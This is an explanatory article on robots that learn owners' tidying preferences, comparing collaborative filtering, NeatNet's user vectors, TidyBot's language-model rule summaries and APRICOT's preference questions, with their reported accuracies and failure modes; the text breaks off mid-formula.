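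With one object missing, the system's placement accuracy was 81%, against 64% for the average-user baseline. With ten missing, it was 59% against 46%. Random placement stayed below 28% throughout. When 12 of the 17 objects were missing, the average-user baseline became more accurate than the system. Five objects are apparently too few to infer a person's preferences from, so a robot filling a nearly empty cupboard would do better to start from what most people do.

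The F-scores for pairs hardly showed this difference, at 0.78 to 0.80 for collaborative filtering and 0.77 for the baseline. Most pairs are probably easy for both methods to predict, since few people keep tuna with sugar, for example. Placing an object correctly depends more on the few pairs that people disagree about, so pair scores are a poor guide to how many things end up on the right shelf.

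Another 15 people tried the same task, finishing arrangements by strangers. With two objects to place, they got 7% wrong, or about two mistakes in 30 placements. The error rose to 27% with four objects and 33% with ten, compared with 41% for the system. Some of what an owner wants may not be visible in the objects already in place.

The researchers also ran the method on a PR2, a research robot with two arms. In each of 25 runs, the robot fetched two objects from a table and chose shelves for them, with 15 objects already in place. It chose the correct shelf for 41 of the 50 objects it fetched (82%). The robot identified objects from printed markers, so recognition was not much of a problem.

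### Disagreeing with one's own answers

All these errors might come from predicting ratings the owner never gave. Abdo ran a small survey in which 16 people rated all 55 pairs among 11 objects, so the system had no ratings to predict. It computed an arrangement for each person from that person's own answers. Only five of the 16 accepted the result unchanged. On average people moved two objects, or about three among the 11 people who moved anything.

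One likely reason is that the answers were inconsistent. There are $2^{55}$, or about 36 quadrillion, ways to answer 55 yes-or-no questions, but only about 600,000 ways to sort 11 objects into at most six groups. Nearly every possible set of answers therefore contains a contradiction like the one with pasta, rice and sauce. People don't answer at random, but someone who considers each pair separately can't easily notice when their answers contradict each other.

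The contradictions can come from a sensible, flexible preference. Someone might be happy to keep the rice with either the pasta or the beans, and so answer yes to both, but not want the pasta with the beans. A yes counts as "I want these together" even when the person means "I would accept these together", so no arrangement can satisfy all three answers.

The clustering may also be part of the problem. Abdo notes that inconsistent ratings make it hard for the eigenvalue method to estimate how many shelves a person wants. Some participants may also have changed their minds when they saw the whole arrangement. But when the system used ratings taken from one person's finished arrangement, which can't contradict each other, it recovered the four-shelf grouping exactly. This is only one cupboard, but it suggests that the questions cause more of the problem than the clustering does.

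These 16 people had already answered every question about pairs, so asking more would not help. Showing the owner a proposed arrangement and letting them correct it would probably be quicker, because moving two objects is less work than answering 55 questions. The corrected shelves also give the robot a consistent set of ratings to learn from.

### What the ratings leave out

The system identifies each object only by its class, such as "book" or "coffee". Nobody has to decide in advance which features matter, but as Abdo acknowledges, the system also ignores size, weight and colour. If every shirt belonged to the class "shirt", it could not represent an owner's preference for separating light clothes from dark ones. The survey could list light shirts and dark shirts as separate objects, but then somebody would have to anticipate the rule, and each new class adds one pair for every existing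 class.

Ramachandruni and Chernova argue that looking only at similarities between pairs misses the broader context of a room. In their later comparison, the method reached a placement accuracy of just 28%.

The survey also has to be large. When Abdo added users 25 at a time, predictions for an object improved steadily. A new kind of object has no ratings, so the robot has to rely on the shop categories until enough people have rated it.

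Even a large survey may not include anyone like the new owner. Suppose a father keeps each child's snacks on a separate shelf, so that two kinds of biscuit belong apart and a biscuit belongs with a yoghurt drink. If nobody in the survey did anything similar, nothing in the data would have led the lists $s_i$ to encode which child eats what. The system can still adjust the father's four numbers to fit his answers as well as possible, but it will be limited to patterns found in other people's habits.

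## Summing up a person's arrangements as a vector: NeatNet

With collaborative filtering, a robot can learn that the fork goes with the knife, but not that the fork goes to the left of the plate. A list of receptacles doesn't capture that either. Everything in a table setting sits on the table, so {(fork, table), (knife, table), (plate, table)} is correct however badly the table is laid. In *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) built NeatNet, which predicts coordinates instead. Like collaborative filtering, it gives each person a user vector and draws on other people's habits, but it works from where the person has put things instead of from ratings of pairs.

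### Squeezing a table into a few numbers

NeatNet consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a scene that the user has arranged, given as a set of objects $s$ and their positions $p$, and computes the user vector $u$. The decoder takes $u$ and the objects, without their positions, and predicts where this person would put each one. In training, the decoder has to rebuild the scene that went into the encoder. Researchers call this design a variational autoencoder. Training minimises the average over all scenes of

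$$L = \lVert D(u, s) - p \rVert^2 + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(u \mid s, p) \,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\,\right],$$

where $D$ is the decoder and $q$ is the encoder's estimate of the user vector.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the decoder's positions and the person's own. Suppose half of all people put the fork 15 cm to the left of the plate's centre and the knife 15 cm to the right, and the other half do the reverse. Without a user vector, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, which puts both the fork and the knife in the middle of the plate, 15 cm from where anyone puts them. A user vector with a single number, +1 for one group and −1 for the other, lets the decoder place both objects correctly, and the cup too if it changes sides with them.

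The vector has only a few numbers for the whole table, so the network does better to use them for traits that affect several objects at once, such as handedness. If the vector had room for every coordinate, the network could copy the positions into it instead.

The second term limits how much the vector can claim about a person. For each number in $u$, the encoder gives a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Training draws a random value from that curve, while a robot in use takes the mean. The KL term measures how far the curve is from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a single number it equals

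$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

An encoder that has learned nothing about the user can leave $m$ at 0 and $\sigma$ at 1, which gives a penalty of zero. A more definite estimate, with $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, gives a penalty of 0.82, so it has to reduce the reconstruction error enough to offset that. The penalty also keeps users' vectors close together, so a new person's vector is more likely to fall where the decoder has learned to produce sensible layouts. The researchers set $\beta$, the penalty's weight, to 0.08 for abstract scenes and to 0.01 for realistic ones, where they wanted more personalized layouts.

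When the NeatNet researchers restricted the vector to two numbers and plotted users as points for the dining table, left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters, although the training data did not include anyone's handedness. Fashae and colleagues object that vectors of this kind capture an overall preference without revealing the factors behind it. The plot only partly resolves this objection, since somebody had to work out what separated the clusters.

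*Set It Up* (2025), which describes another system for arranging objects, instead includes an explicit rule in its table-setting instructions that swaps "left of" and "right of" for a left-handed diner. An owner could read and correct such a rule, but someone has to think of handedness before the robot can account for it.

### Any number of objects, several scenes

Many neural networks need an input of fixed size, and dinner tables don't have a fixed number of objects. NeatNet therefore treats a scene as a graph, with a node for each object and a line between every two nodes. A graph attention layer computes a new description $h_i$ of each object from the others:

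$$h_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} W x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}}}.$$

Here $x_j$ describes object $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $z_{ij}$ is a learned score for how much object $j$ matters to object $i$. The fraction turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the fork, knife and cup have scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the plate, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a spoon adds a fourth score and shrinks the other weights, but requires no new learned numbers, because the layer uses the same $W$ and the same scoring function for every pair. The encoder then adds up the descriptions of all the objects into one fixed-length list and computes the user vector from it.

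If a person has arranged several scenes, the encoder computes a vector for each and averages them. The decoder has to rebuild all the scenes from this one average, which favours traits that recur, such as handedness or a liking for compact layouts. But if someone sorts books by colour and kitchenware by shape, the average might fall halfway between the two habits and describe neither.

NeatNet represents an object using the word embedding of its name. The embeddings come from FastText, a model trained on over 600 billion words and pieces of words from the web. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "pen" and "pencil", have similar embeddings. A small network, trained together with the rest of NeatNet, extracts the information in these embeddings that helps predict positions. NeatNet can therefore place an object that nobody in the training data arranged. But two objects named "mug"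 have the same embedding, even if one is the owner's favourite.

### Eight people rate the results

To collect arrangements, Kapelyukh and Johns built a 3D simulator that runs in a web browser and shared the link on social media. Seventy-five people spent about five minutes each dragging and rotating objects in a few scenes. The scenes were a dining table, an office desk and two abstract scenes of coloured shapes, which people had to sort into two lines, either by colour or by shape. The researchers trained NeatNet on data from 67 of them and tested it on the other eight.

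In the simplest test, NeatNet tidied a known scene. The encoder received the test user's own arrangement, the decoder rebuilt it, and the user rated the result from 0 (completely untidy) to 10 (perfectly tidy).

| Method | Dining table | Office desk | Average over scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position of each object | 2.34 | 2.22 | 2.70 |
| NeatNet without the user vector | 2.58 | 3.70 | 3.63 |
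| Non-personal layout model | 6.98 | 7.82 | 7.40 (these two scenes only) |
| Copy of the user's own example | 8.60 | 9.18 | 8.51 |
| NeatNet | 9.12 | 8.90 | 8.76 |

NeatNet's arrangements scored slightly higher on average than the users' own. The researchers attribute this to people placing objects a little carelessly by hand, which NeatNet smooths out using what it has learned from others. That is plausible, but the difference is only 0.25 points among eight raters, with standard deviations of about 1, and the users' own arrangements scored higher on the office desk. A robot that has already seen the finished desk could also just copy it. The test mainly shows that the short vector keeps most of what these users cared about.

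The score of 3.63 without the user vector probably overstates how much personal information matters. The researchers replaced the vector with zeros, which may lie between the vectors of left-handed and right-handed users and so produce a compromise that suits neither.

The non-personal layout model is a fairer comparison. For every pair of objects, it learns which displacements are common among the training users, and it allows for more than one, such as a cup to the left or right of the plate. It then searches for an arrangement in which all the displacements are likely. This tends to give a layout that some people would use, rather than an average of several layouts.

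On the two scenes where both were tested, the layout model scored 7.40 and NeatNet 9.01. All eight users preferred NeatNet in a direct comparison, a result with a 1 in 256 chance if they had chosen at random. So the user vector probably helped. But placing objects at their average positions scored only 2.28 on the same scenes, so the layout model achieved most of NeatNet's improvement over that baseline without any information about the user.

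Later work from the same laboratory also suggests that people share much of their idea of a tidy table. In *DALL-E-Bot* (Kapelyukh, Vosylius and Johns, 2022), an image generator drew the objects in front of a robot in a neat arrangement, which the robot then copied. Forty people rated photographs of the results on a scale from 1 to 10, with averages of 8.01 for a dining table and 7.56 for a desk. These ratings are high for a method that used no examples from any user, though they are not directly comparable with NeatNet's because the scenes and the scale differ.

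### Forks differ more than plates

Measuring distances shows more clearly which objects need personal information. Kapelyukh and Johns hid one object at a time from each test user's dining table and had NeatNet predict its position.

| Hidden object | Average position: error in cm | NeatNet: error in cm |
|---|---|---|
| Plate | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| Cup | 11.42 | 5.72 |
| Knife | 13.48 | 1.44 |
| Fork | 15.06 | 1.18 |

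Nearly everyone put the plate in the same place, so the average position was slightly more accurate than NeatNet's prediction. For the fork, the average was 15 cm off, probably because people put it on different sides of the plate. NeatNet's prediction was much closer, since the side a person uses can be predicted from how they arrange the rest of the table.

A robot may not need a stored user vector for this. Kapelyukh and colleagues ran a similar test with ten left-handed and right-handed people, who could also name other positions they would accept for each object. Their image generator worked only from the objects already on the table. It placed the knife a median of 2.1 cm from the nearest acceptable position, and the fork a median of 4.95 cm. A user vector from past arrangements should therefore be most useful when the table is empty and offers no clues.

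### A laptop, a blue box and a second scene

The tests of generalisation are narrower, since only two objects were missing from the training data. One was a laptop, which NeatNet placed on the desk, scoring 9.16. Placing it next to the object with the most similar name scored 1.70, because that object was the desktop computer and the laptop ended up under the desk. Using a weighted average of the positions of the three most similar objects scored 7.80.

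The other object was a blue box, bigger than any in training. NeatNet put it at the right end of a row ordered by size, a placement that scored 8.10. This is extrapolation, but it doesn't test the word embeddings, because the researchers described the abstract shapes by size, colour and form. The laptop is the only unseen object that NeatNet placed by name, and the keyboard and monitor on the desk gave plenty of hints about where it should go.

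NeatNet scored highest, 9.65, when predicting how a user would arrange one abstract scene after seeing how they had arranged the other. Copying a random training user's arrangement scored 5.88, and placing each object according to where the user had put the most similar ones scored 6.94. Users were told to sort only by colour or by shape, so the user vector needed to encode little more than that choice. The network had also trained on other people's arrangements of the scene it was predicting. The experiment doesn't show whether the way a person arranges their desk predicts how they arrange their dining table, or whether NeatNet could lay out a room that nobody in its training data had arranged.

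### Exact positions on other tables

People seem to care about exact positions. In *DegustaBot*, Newman, Gupta and colleagues (2024) collected 995 table settings from 199 people, then shifted and rotated the objects and asked the same people to rate the altered tables. When the error was below 0.01, apparently as a fraction of the picture's width, about 73% of people were likely to find the table acceptable. When it was below 0.05, only a third were. So a robot could put every object in the correct receptacle and still displease most of these people.

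Newman and colleagues gave a vision-language model pictures of a person's earlier tables instead of training a user vector. The model's layout error fell from 0.174 with no pictures to 0.116 with two and 0.108 with four. They argue that systems trained on a collection of preferences, including NeatNet, often work poorly for people outside the collection because individuals differ so much. NeatNet did well with its eight test users, but eight is too few to show whether this criticism is right.

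NeatNet's layouts are also less reliable on more complicated tables. *SceneScore* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2023) retested it on computer-generated tables with two place settings at any angle around the table. NeatNet placed a missing object 21.7 cm from its correct position on average, compared with 4.4 cm for the paper's newer method. NeatNet records an object's position on the table, not its position relative to its neighbours. The left of the plate is always in the same direction from one fixed seat, but in this test the direction changed with the seat. NeatNet also did not reliably distinguish between two forks.

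Absolute positions can't be the whole explanation, because a version of the newer method that used them was off by only 6.5 cm. In another test, a variant of NeatNet learned to line up knives and forks by type and size, then had to place spoons, which it had never seen. Its error was 17.3 cm, compared with 4.76 cm for the newer method. None of these tables belonged to a particular person, so the tests measure how well NeatNet learns layout rules more than how well it learns preferences.

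Predicting coordinates can cause a different problem on shelves. Suppose an owner keeps the peanut butter on a shelf at 30 cm half the time and on one at 60 cm the other half. If nothing in the scene indicates which shelf to use, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 45 cm, where there is no shelf. A system that chooses between receptacles would at least pick one of the two shelves, and a list of acceptable places could easily include both.

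Coordinates from one room also mean little in another. Ramachandruni and Chernova trained and tested NeatNet separately in each environment, and its placement accuracy was still only 28%, which they attributed to having little training data for each one. Collin and Ayub train their embeddings on a single user, whereas NeatNet can learn a scene only after other people have arranged it. Even if 67 people will lay the same simulated table, they are unlikely to arrange a copy of each new owner's kitchen.

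## Turning a few examples into written rules: TidyBot

With TidyBot, Wu and colleagues' system, the owner types a few example placements, a language model sums them up in a sentence, and the robot uses that sentence as the owner's sorting rule. Unlike NeatNet, TidyBot doesn't need examples of how other people arrange things.

TidyBot also chooses only a receptacle, not an exact position, so it needs no geometry. *Set It Up* adapted TidyBot to lay out objects precisely, which required adding the table's layout and the objects' sizes to the prompt.

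### One sentence about four garments

One owner puts a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer and two dark shirts in the closet. TidyBot's software rewrites these examples as a short computer program that lists the four garments and the two receptacles, then gives one command per example, such as `pick_and_place("yellow shirt", "drawer")`. The program ends with an unfinished comment, a note explaining the code above it, which contains only the word "Summary". The language model completes it with "Put light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet."

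Wu and colleagues chose this format because language models have learned from a lot of code and other software can easily read the output. The prompt contains three finished examples with good summaries, placed above the owner's garments. In one, yoga pants and Nike shorts go in the hamper while a wool sweater and black jeans go on the bed, and the summary puts "athletic clothes" in the hamper. The researchers use the same three examples for every owner, so nobody has to write new ones for a new home.

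A second prompt contains the finished summary, a list of new garments, the two receptacles and the beginning of a command. The model completes the commands, putting the black and navy socks in the closet and the white and beige shirts in the drawer. This prompt leaves out the owner's four examples, so the summary has to contain everything the robot has learned about the owner, much as the user vector does in NeatNet.

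Collaborative filtering couldn't separate light shirts from dark ones if both belonged to the class "shirt". TidyBot can, but only because the owner typed "yellow" and "black". An owner who typed just "shirt" each time would have given the model three shirts in two places and no information about how they differed.

TidyBot uses the same two steps to decide whether to place an object carefully or toss it, starting from the owner's examples of each. For the four garments, the model's summary is to place shirts and toss socks. In the paper's printed example, however, the owner wants the dark purple shirt tossed, so the summary contradicts one of the four examples. This may only be a misprint, but such a mistake couldn't be detected from the second prompt, which no longer includes the examples.

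### Labels for the camera

The benchmark names objects in words, but a robot sees only a picture of something on the floor and has to connect it to the rule. Another prompt extracts the object categories from the summary, in this case "light-colored clothing" and "dark-colored clothing". These become the labels for CLIP, a neural network trained to match pictures with text.

CLIP turns the photograph into an embedding $v$ and each label $c$ into an embedding $w_c$ of the same length. The robot then picks the label with the highest cosine similarity,

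$$\text{label} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \frac{v \cdot w_c}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert w_c \rVert},$$

where $C$ is the set of labels from the owner's rule. The fraction measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If a photograph of the navy socks had a similarity of 0.27 with the dark label and 0.24 with the light one (invented values), the robot would take the socks to the closet. It wouldn't need to recognise them as socks.

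Stanford University's *This robot learns to clean your space* describes the physical robot as a box-shaped platform on powered wheels, with a seven-jointed arm and a two-fingered gripper. A camera above the room finds the nearest object on the floor. The robot drives to it and takes a close-up, and CLIP chooses a label for the object. The language model uses that label to choose a receptacle and whether to place or toss the object, and the robot carries out the choice. The robot repeats this until it finds nothing more on the floor.

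The project page by Wu and colleagues lists the rules from four of the real trials. In one, light clothing goes in a seagrass laundry basket and dark clothing in a white one. In another, the robot places clothing on the sofa and wooden blocks in a drawer, and tosses snacks, cans and fruit into three different containers.

Some rules are harder to turn into labels. If an owner keeps shirts on the sofa and other clothes in the closet, one of the labels would be something like "other clothes", which doesn't describe any particular appearance. CLIP also always chooses one of the labels it has, so it would label an umbrella lying among the laundry as either light or dark clothing, and the robot would put it away with the clothes.

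### Ninety-six households in writing

To test the rules separately from the robot, Wu and colleagues wrote 96 scenarios, 24 each for a living room, a bedroom, a kitchen and a pantry. Each scenario has two to five receptacles, and each receptacle has two seen objects, which serve as the owner's examples, and two unseen objects, which the system has to place. The scenarios average 3.5 receptacles, for a total of 672 unseen placements. The researchers average placement accuracy across scenarios, so a scenario with four unseen objects counts as much as one with ten.

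The main tests used the language model text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from late 2022. The researchers set it to always give its most likely continuation, so the same examples should produce the same rule each time.

| Method | Placement accuracy on unseen objects |
|---|---|
| Common sense, without the owner's examples | 45.6% |
| WordNet | 67.5% |
| RoBERTa embeddings | 77.8% |
| Owner's examples, without a summary | 78.5% |
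| CLIP embeddings | 83.7% |
| Summary by the language model | 91.2% |
| Summary by a person | 97.5% |

WordNet is a hand-built dictionary that links each word to more general ones. The WordNet method puts a new object in the same place as the seen object that is the fewest links away. It did worst among the methods that used the examples, even though the researchers matched 694 missing object names to WordNet entries by hand. The two embedding methods also copy the placement of the most similar seen object. Here CLIP compares only the objects' names, not pictures of them.

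Writing a summary raised the language model's accuracy from 78.5% to 91.2% with the same examples. Wu and colleagues found that without a summary, the model tended to choose sensible places that didn't match the owner's examples. In their illustration with clothes, it puts both new pairs of socks in the drawer and both new shirts in the closet, as it does without any examples. A summary makes this mistake less likely because the model has to settle on a pattern before it sees the new clothes.

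That may also explain why CLIP embeddings did better than the language model without a summary, because copying the nearest example is crude but always uses the examples.

The researchers compare the benefit of summaries to the improvement earlier work found when language models write out intermediate steps. Many current models already do this before they answer, so a separate summary would probably improve their accuracy less. An owner might still want a summary because they can read it.

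### Plastic here, metal there

The researchers labelled each scenario with the kinds of sorting it required. Most scenarios have more than one label, so the counts below add up to more than 96.

| Sorting criterion | Example | Scenarios | CLIP embeddings | Language model's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Clothes here, toys there | 86 | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Attribute | Plastic here, metal there | 27 | 79.8% | 85.6% |
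| Function | Winter clothes here, summer clothes there | 24 | 85.5% | 93.9% |
| Subcategory | Shirts on the sofa, other clothes in the closet | 31 | 84.7% | 90.1% |
| Multiple categories | Books and toys together on the shelf | 17 | 87.9% | 93.5% |

TidyBot was least accurate when sorting by attribute, at 85.6%. Embeddings also had trouble with attributes, and Wu and colleagues suggest that embeddings may not encode the one a particular owner cares about, such as weight. A language model can at least write "heavy items" in a summary, but it first has to work out from two examples per receptacle that the owner sorts by weight rather than colour, material or size.

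The human-written summaries help separate mistakes in writing a rule from mistakes in following it. When the same language model used them to place the unseen objects, it got 97.5% right, so it misplaced about 2.5% even with a good rule. The other 6.3 points of error come from the rules it wrote for itself.

Better models may not recover all of those 6.3 points. The people who wrote the summaries presumably knew which rule each scenario was meant to illustrate, while the model had to infer it. When the examples fit two rules equally well, even a perfect model would sometimes choose the wrong one.

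Similar evidence comes from puzzles in which a person or program has to use a few examples to work out a rule for transforming lists. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) found that language models that proposed and tested hypotheses could learn such rules about as well as people, but were still limited by their ability to propose good hypotheses.

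The benchmark also makes the task easier in some ways. A person could write a short summary for each scenario that placed nearly every object correctly, so the imaginary owners must be quite consistent. Each object has just one correct receptacle, which leaves out flexible preferences. Real people's arrangements are less orderly, and when Collin and Ayub tested a version of TidyBot on them, it got only 44% right.

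### What forty people preferred

Forty people checked the benchmark's reference answers by comparing TidyBot's placements with those of CLIP embeddings, the strongest of the simpler methods. They didn't know which method had produced which arrangement. Each person judged 24 scenarios, which gave ten judgements per scenario and 960 in total.

They preferred TidyBot's placements 46.9% of the time and the CLIP method's 19.1% of the time. The other 34.1% were ties, some of which the researchers recorded automatically because both methods gave exactly the same arrangement. Excluding ties, TidyBot won 71% of the comparisons, and a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

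The gap was widest for sorting by function, where people preferred TidyBot 60.0% of the time and the CLIP method 11.2%. Yet TidyBot's lead in accuracy there was 8.4 points, not much more than its overall lead of 7.5. Wu and colleagues explain that the CLIP method sometimes made glaring mistakes, such as storing dress trousers with sweatpants. Placement accuracy counts that the same as any other misplaced object, but the participants apparently minded it more.

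Because participants judged somebody else's examples and not their own homes, they could make the same mistakes as the model. If the owner of the four garments had the dark-shirts rule in mind, the model and most participants would probably choose the light-and-dark rule instead, and that would count as a success in the study.

### 240 objects on a real floor

In the real-world trials, the robot tidied eight scenarios three times each, with ten unseen objects per scenario. It put the object in the correct receptacle in 204 of 240 attempts (85.0%), taking 15 to 20 seconds per object. Wu and colleagues also report how often each stage worked, so the 36 failures can be traced to particular stages.

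| Stage | Success rate | Objects remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead camera finds the object | 92.5% | 222 |
| CLIP chooses the right label | 95.5% | 212 |
| Language model chooses the receptacle and placing or tossing | 100% | 212 |
| Robot picks up the object and puts it away | 96.2% | 204 |

Multiplying the rates gives

$$0.925 \times 0.955 \times 1.00 \times 0.962 = 0.850,$$

which is the overall result. Perception therefore accounts for 28 of the 36 failures, and handling for the other eight. The language model didn't cause any.

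However, its perfect score covers only eight sets of preferences, and the summaries for those eight evidently worked. On the written benchmark, the model's own rules placed 91.2% of unseen objects correctly. If the rules in the robot trials had been only that accurate, the robot would have put away roughly $0.850 \times 0.912$, or 78%, of the objects.

The room also made things easier for the robot. Overhead cameras tracked the robot and the objects, and the researchers entered the positions of the receptacles by hand. The robot gripped everything from above and couldn't drive over objects, so a badly cluttered floor would have stopped it. *RoboTidy* (2025), a later benchmark with photorealistic simulated homes, criticises TidyBot for limited robustness across different environments.

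### Why broad labels help

The written rules also made the robot better at recognising objects. Wu and colleagues tested three image models, each with three sets of labels, on the 222 close-up photographs they had saved from the trials. ViLD and OWL-ViT detect separate objects within a picture, while CLIP gives one label to the whole picture.

| Labels | CLIP | ViLD | OWL-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories from the summary | 95.5% | 76.1% | 45.9% |
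| Names of the objects in the scenario | 70.7% | 59.9% | 24.8% |
| Names of the objects in all scenarios | 52.3% | 36.5% | 18.5% |

CLIP had to choose among two to five labels, such as "fruit" and "clothing", when given the summary's categories, but among 65 when given the full list of object names. The longer list allowed more mistakes, and many of its names presumably described things that look alike. All three models did better with the broad categories.

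The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit for tidying. If CLIP calls an apple an orange, the 52.3% figure counts that as an error, but a robot that keeps all fruit on one shelf would still put the apple in the right place. The more important advantage may be that nobody has to list every object's name. A home contains far more than 65 kinds of object, and Wu and colleagues point out that asking the owner to name each one would be impractical.

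CLIP's usual mistake was to label something in the background instead of the object in the foreground. It also often failed to treat a phrase as a unit, so "white socks" could match almost anything white. This particularly affects owners who sort by colour or material, since their labels depend on such phrases. Even if the language model writes a good rule about white socks, the robot might apply it to a white mug.

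### Lists and merged drawers

Wu and colleagues describe two ways a summary can fail. The more common one is that the model lists the examples instead of generalising from them. For the four garments, such a summary might read, "Put yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple shirts and black shirts in the closet." This is accurate but doesn't cover the navy socks, so the model has to guess where they go, perhaps from what most people do with socks.

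In the other kind of failure, the summary merges receptacles. Suppose an owner keeps T-shirts in the top drawer and jumpers in the bottom drawer. If the model writes "Put clothes in the drawers", the rule allows a new T-shirt to go in either drawer, and a random choice would be wrong half the time.

A list should still work for the seen objects and mainly lower scores on the unseen ones, while a merged summary should lower scores on both. The researchers tested four language models, all from 2023 or earlier, on both sets of objects.

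| Language model | Seen objects | Unseen objects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 91.8% | 91.2% | 0.6 points |
| code-davinci-002 | 88.6% | 83.2% | 5.4 points |
| text-davinci-002 | 84.1% | 75.7% | 8.4 points |
| PaLM 540B | 84.6% | 75.7% | 8.9 points |

Wu and colleagues think the two older GPT-3 versions had larger gaps because those models' summaries list the seen objects. PaLM, a Google model, had slightly better common sense than text-davinci-003 but had particular trouble when there were many receptacles to choose from.

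With text-davinci-003, mistakes were about as frequent for seen objects as for unseen ones, so lists probably didn't cause most of the remaining mistakes, though they may still have been the most common kind of faulty summary. Merged receptacles and rules that contradict some of the owner's examples would fit the similar error rates better.

Many of the mistakes on seen objects are avoidable. The owner has already typed where these things go, so the robot could look them up instead of working them out from the summary. It could also use the examples to check a new rule. If the rule sends the owner's jumper to the top drawer, the model should write another one. The procedure that Wu and colleagues describe doesn't include this check, though it would take only one more prompt.

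### A good rule for somebody else

Checking a rule against the examples can't catch every bad rule. A rule that only lists the examples passes, and so does a general rule that fits them but isn't the owner's. For example, the light-and-dark summary would pass even if the owner had the dark-shirts rule in mind.

This failure is harder to notice than the other two. An awkward list looks like a poor summary, and a rule that mentions "drawers" is obviously vague. But "Put light-colored clothes in the drawer" sounds like something a person would say, and could be right for most people who gave those examples.

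The knowledge that makes language models useful may contribute to the problem. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robots that follow language, attributes incorrect summaries to the models' large amount of general knowledge, which isn't specific to the task. A model trained on a lot of text about laundry will likely recognize quickly that someone separates light clothes from dark ones. It may be slower to recognize that someone keeps apart the clothes that belonged to her mother, and typed examples such as "blue cardigan" wouldn't help.

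Producing several candidate rules reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *APRICOT* (2024), a system that asks the owner questions to choose between candidate rules, sometimes fails because none of the candidates fully captures what the owner wants.

### Newer models on the same scenarios

Language models have improved greatly since text-davinci-003, but published results on this benchmark have improved much less. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement*, tested a system based on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They consider it tedious to collect examples for every new scene, so they designed their system to infer an owner's preferences from how the room already looks. It describes what each receptacle seems to be for, based on its contents and surroundings. For example, it might describe a table by the front door with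 outdoor things on it as an "entryway organizing console", a good place for keys.

Li and colleagues tested their system on TidyBot's scenarios, giving it the owner's examples as if they were objects already in place. It placed 91.4% of the unseen objects correctly, compared with 90.7% for TidyBot. TidyBot's figure differs from the original 91.2% because Li and colleagues averaged over the five sorting criteria, weighted by the number of objects. Their system did better than TidyBot on attributes (88.8% versus 85.6%) and slightly worse on subcategories (89.1% versus 90.1%).

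The difference of 0.7 points is small, and the comparison uses TidyBot's published scores from 2023, with its older language model, so it doesn't show whether describing receptacles works better than summarising examples. A newer model and a different method still got nearly 9% of the objects wrong, perhaps because the examples in some scenarios don't contain enough information for any system to find the intended rule.

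Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *From Templates to Natural Language*, tested only the second half of the task. They gave openly available models the human-written summaries and had them place the objects. The best, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, got 82% of the unseen objects right. After the researchers trained it further on instructions for arranging coloured shapes on a grid, it got 95%, even though this training contained nothing about homes.

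Two Qwen3 models scored zero both before and after the extra training, and CodeLlama-7B fell from 55% to 4%. These models probably struggled more with the required output format than with following a rule about toys and shelves. Before the extra training, the Qwen3 models broke the format in more than 80% of cases on the grid task. Chalamalasetti and colleagues also used compressed versions of all the open models, which may have lowered the scores.

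Even the 95% is slightly below the 97.5% that text-davinci-003 achieved with human-written summaries, though the prompts were different. In 2023, a good model with a suitable prompt could already follow a clear rule almost every time. The models of 2026 would probably also write better rules, with fewer lists and fewer merged drawers, but four garments would still be too few to show whether this owner has a preference about socks.

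### Rules that an owner can correct

The owner does know, however, and can correct TidyBot's rules because they are in ordinary language. Someone who wants only dark shirts in the closet can change the summary to "Put dark shirts in the closet and all other clothes in the drawer." The robot can then apply the new rule to every garment it finds, without further training. An owner who disagreed with NeatNet's placements would have only a few numbers to edit, with no obvious meaning.

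*Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming* (2024) describes a smart-home system that turns a person's request into automation rules and shows them in plain language. The user can then rephrase the request or edit the rules directly.

Wu and colleagues present readability as an advantage of their method, but they didn't test whether owners notice and correct bad rules. The human-written summaries raised accuracy on unseen objects from 91.2% to 97.5%, which suggests how much correcting the rules could help. A busy owner might not do as well as the people who wrote those summaries, because they had a whole scenario in front of them, while an owner has to think of objects that aren't there.

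An owner thinking only of shirts could easily approve a rule about light and dark clothes. They would be more likely to spot the problem if the robot also showed a few placements that follow from the rule, such as black socks in the closet. Similarly, most of Abdo's participants noticed something they wanted to move only after they saw the arrangement that followed from their answers.

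## Asking the owner questions: APRICOT and later teaching systems

An owner can correct a bad rule only after noticing it. The robot could instead ask where the black socks go, but it would have to choose that question from all those it could ask about clothes and decide when to stop asking. Wang, Chin and colleagues worked on both problems in *APRICOT*, a 2024 system for putting groceries away in a fridge. Two studies from September 2026 examined more closely what it is like to teach a robot.

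### Five guesses about a fridge

The owner first puts groceries away twice in front of a camera. A vision-language model compares the pictures from before and after and writes down where each item went. From this text, a language model proposes candidate preferences, such as keeping all the fruit on the left of the top shelf. The system keeps only candidates that agree with every placement in both demonstrations. It uses five candidates and gives each a starting probability of 1/5.

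A language model then writes two yes-or-no questions about how each pair of candidates differs. Five candidates form ten pairs, which gives 20 questions. The preparation takes 142 calls to language models, and the average times that Wang and colleagues report add up to nearly ten minutes. After that, picking a question takes milliseconds, so the owner doesn't have to wait between questions.

### One question about black socks

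When the owner gives answer $o$ to question $q$, the system updates the probability of each candidate preference $\theta_i$:

$$P(\theta_i \mid q, o) = \frac{P(o \mid q, \theta_i)\,P(\theta_i)}{P(o, q)}.$$

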